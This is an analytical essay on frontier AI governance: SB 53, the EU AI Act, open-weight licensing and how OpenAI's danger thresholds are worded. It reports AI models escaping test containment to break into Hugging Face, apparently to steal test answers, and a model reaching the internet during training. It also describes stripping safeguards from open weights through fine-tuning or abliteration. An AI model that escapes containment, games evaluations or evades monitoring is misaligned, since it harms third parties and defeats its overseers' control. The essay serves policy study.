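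Google did publish some relevant results on the first day. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a business directory entry, they included scores of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and 54.8% on ExploitGym, two cybersecurity tests, both measured without the model's safeguards. Google also reported that none of the attacks in one outside benchmark misled the model with hidden instructions. These figures show what Carbon can do and how well it resists one kind of attack, but they are not an assessment of whether its remaining risks were acceptable.

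It is less clear whether a model card accompanied the limited release. Google DeepMind's list of cards includes Gemini 4 Argon, the previous flagship, but not Carbon, in a version whose newest entry is dated 5 November. This is weak evidence that Google had published no card by then, because the list may have been incomplete. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models before release, as TrustList notes, so officials may have learned things that the public did not.

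Under SB 53, the defenders are third parties, and finding flaws in software is a use of the model. On that reading, a report was due on 28 October. Google's wish to gather feedback suggests the defenders were evaluating the model instead, and if Google counted them as evaluators, no public report was due until 10 November. But TrustList lists a price of $2 per million input tokens from the first day, and companies don't usually charge people for evaluating their products.

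Limited access is a precaution, since it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Developers might skip this stage if a rule made it very burdensome. But a developer that plans a general release within two weeks has to write the report anyway, so publishing it when limited access begins would probably add little work. There is a stronger reason to wait when the report would contain details that attackers could use, but SB 53 already allows a developer to redact those.

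### When the danger comes before any release

An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can be dangerous before outsiders can use it, contrary to the assumption in all of these disputes. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later.

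OpenAI had not told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full abilities. The model that did most of the work was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report drawing on OpenAI's later account.

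A promise to test or report on a model before release would have had no effect here, because there was no release. The EU AI Act's main duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, and the Act's exemption for testing fits this case closely. The Seoul commitments cover a model's whole life, but the duty to assess risks before and during training applies only "as appropriate". SB 53 requires large developers to manage risks from internal use, but does not specify whether a test run counts as use.

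SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and it isn't clear that this was one. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but not an escape from the test, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. It is harder to decide whether the models deceived OpenAI or only got past its controls.

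OpenAI's own policy went further than the law in some respects, such as covering some important agents that were used only internally. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* required adequate safeguards before deployment once a model reached the "High" threshold, and required safeguards during development only at "Critical". OpenAI has stated that Astra, for which it could not yet rule out the "Critical" level, took no part in the incident. The requirement for safeguards during development does not seem to have applied to the models that were involved, whatever rating they deserved.

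OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because it considered these the riskiest activities. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI does not seem to have been looking for a loophole. It had made a plausible guess about where the danger lay, but the danger arose during evaluation, which is neither a deployment to staff nor a training run.

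Commitments that covered "internal deployment" as well as release would apply to models used by staff, but they could still miss models being tested. A developer could accurately say that such a model had not been deployed to anyone.

Research can also be riskier than public use in some ways. 日本時事新聞 lists three reasons that OpenAI gives for strict controls at this stage. Research models may not have finished their safety training or review. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

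Release is still a useful trigger for some duties. Outsiders can see when it happens, and publicly reporting on every unfinished version would be a lot of work for little benefit. Nor can a rule require a full evaluation before anyone runs a model, since evaluating the model involves running it. During testing, a developer's duties are therefore mostly to contain and monitor the model, and to report publicly if something goes wrong.

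### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI first changed its containment and monitoring. Immediately after the incident, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let them resume case by case under tighter controls. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its existing models. For Astra, the requirement covered every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, which helps explain why a company might prefer a narrow definition of what to monitor.

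In August, OpenAI said that its teams should pause a run if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the case three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. If the August rule applied, the monitoring worked well but OpenAI stopped the run much too late. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and later built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

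The company also began to move its safety reviews earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would make training itself a trigger for safety review. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments that the risks are acceptable.

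OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for real work outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI considers this step a large change in risk, and tests beforehand whether the model behaves as intended and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor.

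This is a considerable improvement on a single check before public release, and it fits the July incident well, because research now has its own safeguards. OpenAI still decides where one stage ends and the next begins. For example, staff who use a model inside the isolated environment count as doing research, even if the work resembles what they would do with a deployed model. That seems a sensible place to draw the line as long as the isolation holds, since the danger depends more on what the model can reach than on what the staff call their work.

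Public reporting has changed less. OpenAI publishes a system card only when it deploys a model externally, which is also when its most capable models undergo outside testing. A model like the one in the July incident could therefore go through every internal review without the public learning what the reviewers found. OpenAI does promise to investigate safeguard failures even when they cause no harm, and to disclose them where possible and appropriate. If its staff disagree about disclosure, an internal group of its leaders decides.

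OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act, is narrower still. It applies OpenAI's risk processes to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", with respect to risks from models that circumvent oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Read literally, OpenAI's sentence covers only the internal risk that the law gives as an example. On that reading, it would leave out the risk of an employee using an unreleased model to help build a weapon, because the model would not be circumventing oversight.

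## Open source, open weights and the exemptions that depend on them

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. They often call these models "open source". That label can free a developer from some duties under the EU AI Act, and publishing the weights takes a model outside one of the White House commitments of July 2023.

### What a developer can publish

Outsiders who have the weights and the inference code (the program that runs the model) can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and use it without the developer's knowledge. To find out how the developer made it, they also need the training code and either the training data or a good description of it. With all of these and enough money, they could build a similar model or check whether the original was trained on the answers to a benchmark. The licence determines which of these things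 they may lawfully do.

"Open weights" means only that people can download the weights, whatever the licence. "Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must also provide:

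- the model's parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

A developer that describes only its weights as open source has to meet the same requirements.

The Initiative did not require developers to release the training data itself. All Things Open explains that EU copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them, and that a stricter rule would have excluded any model built on private medical data. Few companies meet even the weaker requirement. According to OSPO Alliance (2025), Pythia, OLMo and Amber, all from research groups, satisfy the definition, while Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite do not.

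### The Llama 4 licence, clause by clause

Meta promoted its Llama models as open source for years. The table compares the main terms of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) with the Initiative's definition.

| Llama 4 licence | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|
| Free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model | Yes, for those who receive the right |
| Products must display "Built with Llama", and AI models built with it must have names that begin with "Llama" | The notice is ordinary attribution, but the naming rule is doubtful |
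| Users must follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy | No, because people must be free to use the model for any purpose |
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | No, because they have to ask permission |
| Anyone who sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes their rights, loses the licence | Doubtful, since a comparable clause in the Apache licence ends only patent rights |
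| The licence covers weights and code, but no information about the training data | No |

Meta applies the user limit only once, to the calendar month before release (March 2025 for Llama 4). A company that exceeded the limit that month has no rights until Meta grants them "in its sole discretion", while a start-up that later grows to a billion users keeps its rights. The limit affects only a handful of companies, presumably including Meta's largest competitors, and has no obvious connection with safety.

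The Acceptable Use Policy does have such a connection, since it bars uses such as developing weapons. But the Initiative's definition makes no exception for dangerous uses, so even a licence that prohibited only building biological weapons would fail to meet it.

### Meta's case and the Initiative's reply

Meta's main argument was that openness speeds up innovation by letting far more people work with the technology, as Mark Zuckerberg said when the company released Llama 2 (Fortune, 2023). Nearly all developers could adapt Llama and sell products based on it without paying Meta, which is much of what they want from open-source software. After the Initiative published its AI definition, Meta added that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not fit the complexity of modern models.

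The Open Source Initiative had objected from the start. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed the wider access but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". A year later, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it argued that nobody needed the new AI definition to judge Llama 3, because the licence already failed the older definition for software, which forbids discrimination against groups of people or fields of activity. The newer licences also excluded people in the European Union. A commenter on the Initiative's forum quoted a similar restriction in Llama 4's licence, which applies to models that handle images as well as text.

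Meta has a point about data, because in 2023 it was unsettled whether the "source" of a model included its training data, a description of that data or neither. Its case is much weaker on the licence. Since the 1990s, licences that limit who may use software, or for what, had not counted as open source, and a limit of 700 million users is no harder to classify when the software is an AI model.

Meta's recent releases fit their labels better. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache licence, which the Initiative approves for software. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model open source. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, considered the licence open source but not the model, because Meta had withheld the training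 data and code.

That October, Meta called a much larger model "open-weight" in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The term is accurate, but the licence still has limits. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that companies selling the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in 12 months, and that Meta prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has a similar revenue limit for its Kimi K3 model.

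### Measuring overstated openness

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) measured how far claims that models were open source matched what companies had released. They graded more than 45 systems that generate text or images on 14 dimensions of openness, including training data, documentation, licensing and means of access. They found that many of the systems described as open source were "'open weight' at best". Critics call such labelling "open-washing".

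Their project grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which covered 123 model families by 27 August 2026 and appears to list them from most to least open. YuLan, from a Chinese university, comes first, followed by Apertus, from a Swiss research initiative. Llama 4 is 86th and Llama 3 is 117th. The last is Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, which the index had accused of setting a new record in open-washing.

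Many neighbouring model families seem to be tied, so small differences in rank mean little, but the broad order is more informative. Research groups and nonprofits made most of the models in the top ten, while the flagship models of large companies tend to rank much lower. Meta ranks higher with models that matter less to its business, placing 16th with a speech recognition model and 17th with a family of small models for phones. Companies may find it easier to be open about models that competitors have little reason to copy.

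Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a second index that December, which also combines the availability of a model with the transparency of its data and methods. The index counts only information that the developer itself has made public. Combined scores show more than a single label does, but a developer can still earn credit for good documentation while withholding the training data. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) designed their index partly for people who need specific guidance, such as which models to use in education. People who want to audit training data need different things to be open than people who want to run a model privately.

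### The EU exemption

A law that exempts open-source models has to classify each model as either open source or not. Liesenfeld (2024), in *State of Open*, warned that the EU AI Act had given the term "open source" legal weight without clearly defining it, which gave companies an incentive to stretch it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied much of the missing definition.

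The developer of a qualifying model does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A developer based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission explains that publishing a model's weights and architecture makes the model fairly transparent, but does not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

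To qualify, a developer must let anybody obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. It may not charge for access, and the Commission also counts less direct methods as charging, such as offering the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. A licence fails if it

- limits the model to research or non-commercial use;
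- prohibits redistribution;
- requires extra licensing above a certain number of users;
- requires separate commercial licences for specific uses.

The developer may require credit and insist that others share modified versions on the same terms. It may also prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups.

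This test is easier to pass than the Initiative's because it doesn't require training code or detailed information about the training data, and it allows restrictions for safety. Meta's three releases illustrate the difference.

| Release | Initiative's AI definition | Commission's licence conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Fails on licence and data | Fails because of the user limit |
| Muse Glimmer | Fails because Meta withheld training data and code | Passes |
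| Muse Spark Open | Fails on licence | Probably fails because of the revenue limit |

The Commission might accept Muse Spark Open's ban on military uses as a safety restriction. The revenue limit would probably fail its test, because the Commission treats a licence as a form of charging if it requires payment for use above a certain scale.

A model that poses systemic risk cannot qualify for the exemption under any licence, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. Legislators created the exemption to encourage research and innovation, and because they considered open models transparent enough to need less paperwork. It excludes models with systemic risk because neither research value nor transparency makes a dangerous model safer. Outsiders can examine published weights for dangerous abilities, but publication does not mean that anyone has done so.

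This limit probably removes many of the strongest open models from the exemption. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the earlier rule of thumb it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens of training. The exemption therefore matters mostly for smaller models, and it mainly spares their developers documentation work. That may give developers some incentive to apply the open-source label too loosely, but a much weaker one than an exemption from safety testing would. Mistakenly claiming the exemption has also been riskier since August 2026, because the Commission can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

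### Published weights and the White House security promise

The White House commitment on securing model weights exempts published weights, whatever their licence. Companies promised to invest in security "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Under the commitments, this means treating the unreleased weights of covered models as core intellectual property, limiting access to staff whose work requires them, storing them securely and watching for insider threats. Meta's licence calls Llama 4 "proprietary", but the promise does not apply to its weights because Meta has released them.

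The limit is sensible in one sense, since nobody can guard a file that anyone may download. Whether it is also a loophole depends on why the weights needed guarding. If the aim was to protect a company's property, it is not a loophole, because the company is free to give that property away. If the aim was to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, publishing the weights defeats that aim more thoroughly than most thefts would. For example, Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, might have a covered model that could help people attack power grids. It would break the promise by leaving the weights on a badly secured server, where one group might steal them, but not by publishing them for everyone.

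Larkfield would still have some of the other duties. The White House text calls for red-teaming and a public report for major new releases, and publishing the weights is surely a release. But it does not oblige a company to keep the weights private if the red-teaming goes badly. The real gap is therefore the lack of a promise about when to publish, which Ee and O'Brien noticed in 2023. Rewording the security clause would not fill it. OpenAI's 2025 framework came closer to doing so by listing the release of a model's weights among the changes that could require a new assessment.

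### The case for open release and the problem of removable safeguards

Open weights have large benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and a business can keep using a model after its developer has stopped selling it. Meta argues that open release helps safety research across the field, which is plausible because researchers outside the large laboratories need the weights to study a model's internal workings. Meta showed that two desktop computers are enough to run Muse Spark Open, so people without data centres can benefit too.

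The same freedom lets people remove a model's safeguards. A company that hosts a model can filter requests, ban users and fix a weakness after somebody finds it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid all of this and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Another method, "abliteration", suppresses the internal pattern behind the refusals. Developers acknowledged this risk in the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of November 2026, which the Dutch government published. Riley notes that Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it would run without the protections of Meta's own services. That should help with ordinary users, but a determined attacker may be able to undo it. Licence restrictions do even less to stop someone already planning a crime.

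EU law does little about the person who removes the safeguards, because someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵, the threshold is more than a million times higher. The European Commission calls this threshold indicative, and its underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, so it could perhaps argue that removing safeguards qualifies, but this would be hard to enforce against an anonymous user.

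Defenders of open release can reply that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, while Kimi K3, which people could already download, scored 85. Withholding Meta's model would therefore have kept little coding ability from an attacker. This is a good argument for releasing models that trail existing open ones, but it has to hold for each dangerous ability separately. Muse Spark Open beat every rival Meta listed on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools.

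The argument also doesn't justify publishing a model that is ahead of all the others. Meta seems to accept this, at least for now. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, and that its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance.

Open release also makes the timing of safety reports more important. Meta published detailed results in a model card for Muse Spark Open and concluded that the model met its framework's conditions for release, but said the full evaluation report would follow. If Meta finds a serious problem while finishing that report, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it.

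## How danger thresholds are worded and read

Even when a commitment covers a model, the strictest duties usually depend on how dangerous the model's abilities are. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI and its critics disagreed twice about the cybersecurity thresholds in 2026, in February over what OpenAI had to do once a model reached High, and in July over whether a model had reached Critical.

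### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, has a table for models rated High, with risks in one column and required safeguards in another. In the cybersecurity row, OpenAI included safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI attached no condition to this requirement in the safeguards column. In the risk column, however, it warned that models able to get past its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every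 other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

OpenAI held that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the misalignment safeguards. With the unstated steps filled in, its argument runs as follows:

1. Each safeguard in the table responds to a risk in the same row.
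2. The only risk in this row that comes from a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy.
3. OpenAI therefore owes the misalignment safeguards only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.
4. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.
5. So OpenAI did not owe the safeguards.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the safeguards column literally and accused OpenAI of breaking both its framework and California's SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The part of its argument that concerns the framework needs these steps:

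1. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber capability.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.
3. OpenAI's staff used the model on a large scale.
4. OpenAI had not put the required safeguards in place.
5. So OpenAI did not follow its framework.

The system card gives considerable support to the third and fourth steps. In it, OpenAI described a large system that monitored its staff's use of Codex. OpenAI conceded that this system checked the model's actions only afterwards, and so would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, the document in which OpenAI has to show that its protections are good enough. The remaining dispute is whether the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards column.

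The framework's wording gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere OpenAI promises to choose safeguards by first working out how a deployment could lead to severe harm. The reading also makes practical sense, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme.

But the framework's table of abilities that OpenAI was still studying has a separate row on long-range autonomy, which counts against OpenAI. The row's stated response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any area. Read alone, that would require a report even for a model that was High only in biology and had no autonomy, which is probably broader than OpenAI intended. The row makes more sense as a response to models with long-range autonomy. In that case, the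 framework already covers High capability combined with autonomy in every area, and the line about misalignment in the cybersecurity row would add very little if it carried the same condition. The biology row has no such line, so a reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI was asking for something extra in cybersecurity.

An appendix to the framework also fits the Midas Project's reading better. It lists claims that OpenAI could establish to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including that the model cannot act autonomously. Low autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI suggests proving it with tests for long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's February reading, the requirement never applies to a model with low autonomy, so the company doesn't have to prove low autonomy in a Safeguards Report.

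The text supports the Midas Project's reading better, although OpenAI may well be describing what it originally meant. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and said future versions would be more explicit. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. Their judgment is perhaps a little harsh, because someone who read only that one row could honestly be unsure. The timing is harder to excuse, because OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card of a model that the stricter reading would have covered. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release.

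OpenAI also had trouble showing that its condition was unmet. It admitted in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

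Other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios in which it had to attack a simulated network, and OpenAI thought its steady progress suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

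OpenAI handled uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy in opposite ways. It treated the model as High for cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but treated autonomy as absent because it did not yet have evidence of it. If it had applied the more cautious rule to both, it would probably have had to put the misalignment safeguards in place, even on its own reading of the table.

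### Whether the July models were "Critical"

The argument over the higher threshold began after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several experts who thought the models met the framework's definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they would meet it on "a plain reading", because the system had worked on its own over a weekend and chained together several zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

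A model can meet OpenAI's definition in either of two ways. One requires that the model, given access to tools, can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Nearly every qualifier in that wording could be used to argue that the July incident doesn't count.

| Wording | How it could exclude the incident | Problem with that reading |
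|---|---|---|
| "all severity levels" | The exploits may not have included the gravest kind, such as control of an operating system's kernel | A model that found only the gravest flaws, and no minor ones, would not qualify either |
| "many" | The models broke into the systems of two companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face | The threshold concerns what a model can do, and one incident shows only part of that |
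| "hardened" | The models got in, so the defences cannot have been very strong | No successful attack could ever count |
| "critical systems" | A website that hosts AI models is not a power grid | OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the dangerous targets, and the models compromised part of it |

Johnston himself raised the doubt about severity levels, which is the most serious of the four because the literal text seems to require the whole range of them. The objection based on the word "many" also has some merit, since one weekend's work against two companies is limited evidence about systems in general.

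A model can also reach Critical if, with nothing more than a general goal to work from, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". This alternative does not mention severity levels or require many systems, and the July models fit it better. In the same row of the table, OpenAI lists attacks that use novel zero-days as an example of a novel operation, and the July attack used at least one. The models also had less direction than the definition allows, because OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face at all. The main remaining question is whether the targets were "hardened", and OpenAI had built the test environment specifically to keep the models in.

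OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review. On 7 August it said it had assessed its previous models as High rather than Critical, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. OpenAI has never named the other model, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company has since deactivated it.

The incident also revived the February dispute. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, which looks very much like long-range autonomy, and OpenAI rated Sol as High in cybersecurity. Even under OpenAI's reading, that combination would have required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of Sol. Johnston asked where they were. OpenAI could reply that the incident happened in a test, not in large-scale internal use, but this would not explain what protections applied when its staff used the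 model for everyday work.

One early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high" and the High one vague. It also noted that the High threshold depends on whether a model can automate attacks, and that models might make human hackers far more effective well before that.

### How OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra

OpenAI soon had to apply the same wording to another model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. By 18 August, OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and a significant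 number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI published strong evidence for this judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

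A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have found reasons here too. A browser and an operating system are hardly "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not report testing every severity level. OpenAI's own summary of the threshold Astra had met left out the phrase about severity and kept the idea of finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems. This was a sensible reading of the definition, and it makes the narrow readings of the July incident harder to defend. The cases may still differ, because full control of an operating system is close to what Johnston thought the July exploits might have lacked.

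It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the framework's requirement to "halt further development" for a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development, as the framework required, but slowing is a weaker duty than halting.

OpenAI has two possible defences. First, in early August it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and for models that it forecasts will reach that level, the framework calls for additional safeguards during development but not explicitly for a halt. Second, a halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". On a literal reading, OpenAI could end a halt by writing the standards down, before it had built anything, although other passages in the framework require safeguards that sufficiently reduce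 the risk during development. By the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it believed it had such safeguards, so on this account the duty to halt never applied.

OpenAI deserves some credit for pausing work before it was sure. But in February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that rating out, while in August, when it could not rule out Critical, it only partly paused work and left the decision for later. A developer that always completes its safeguards before it confirms the rating will never have to halt. The public might want that, if the safeguards are good and work on the model stays within them in the meantime. But it could also give developers a reason to put off an unwelcome rating.

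In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs. It described three-stage reviews in November, but version 2 still appears to be the latest numbered edition of the Preparedness Framework. If so, the sentence that OpenAI promised in February to clarify has not changed since.

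### Harm floors

A threshold can also exclude dangers by requiring a large amount of harm. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". An ability that could not plausibly cause harm on this scale does not get a High or Critical threshold, however likely it is to cause lesser harm.

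California's SB 53 sets a much lower floor. As Nolan summarises it, the law covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model to shut down hospital computers across a country, killing 400 people and causing $30 billion in damage, the attack would be far above California's floor but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal compliance document.

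OpenAI says it set the floor high because the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and it notes that its other safety work also covers smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the other work lacks the framework's thresholds, so outsiders have less to hold the company to.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, and set its Critical level at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Version 2 dropped the category because its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, and OpenAI said it would deal with them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society would also have to respond to AI persuasion in other ways, but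 did not think this excused OpenAI. Measuring harm in deaths and dollars also has a more general problem, since a manipulated election could do enormous damage without adding much to either total.

One of OpenAI's four further criteria for tracking an ability is that the ability can be measured. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, among other abilities, in the less demanding "research" group, partly because it considered the threat models for autonomy insufficiently mature. This is understandable, because nobody can set a precise threshold without a test. But it also means that a company can have fewer obligations for a danger because it has not yet learned to measure it, and OpenAI benefited from this in February.

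### What the model is compared with

Many thresholds are based on how much a model adds to what people could already do. Without such a comparison, a search engine might meet them. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

The baseline date can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon, that each year's new models add three percentage points, and that a company regards an increase of five points as meaningful. No model crosses the threshold if the company compares each one with the previous year's tools, but the second year's models cross it if the comparison is always with 2021, because the chance has by then risen six points, to 7%. OpenAI's clause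 is one of the better ones in the framework because it fixes the date before ChatGPT's release, which stops the company's own earlier models from raising the baseline.

The phrase "unlimited access" has a slight opposite effect. Real novices have limited time, money and patience, and a model may help them mainly by saving all three. A comparison with someone who can use every textbook and search tool of 2021 indefinitely leaves out some of that help.

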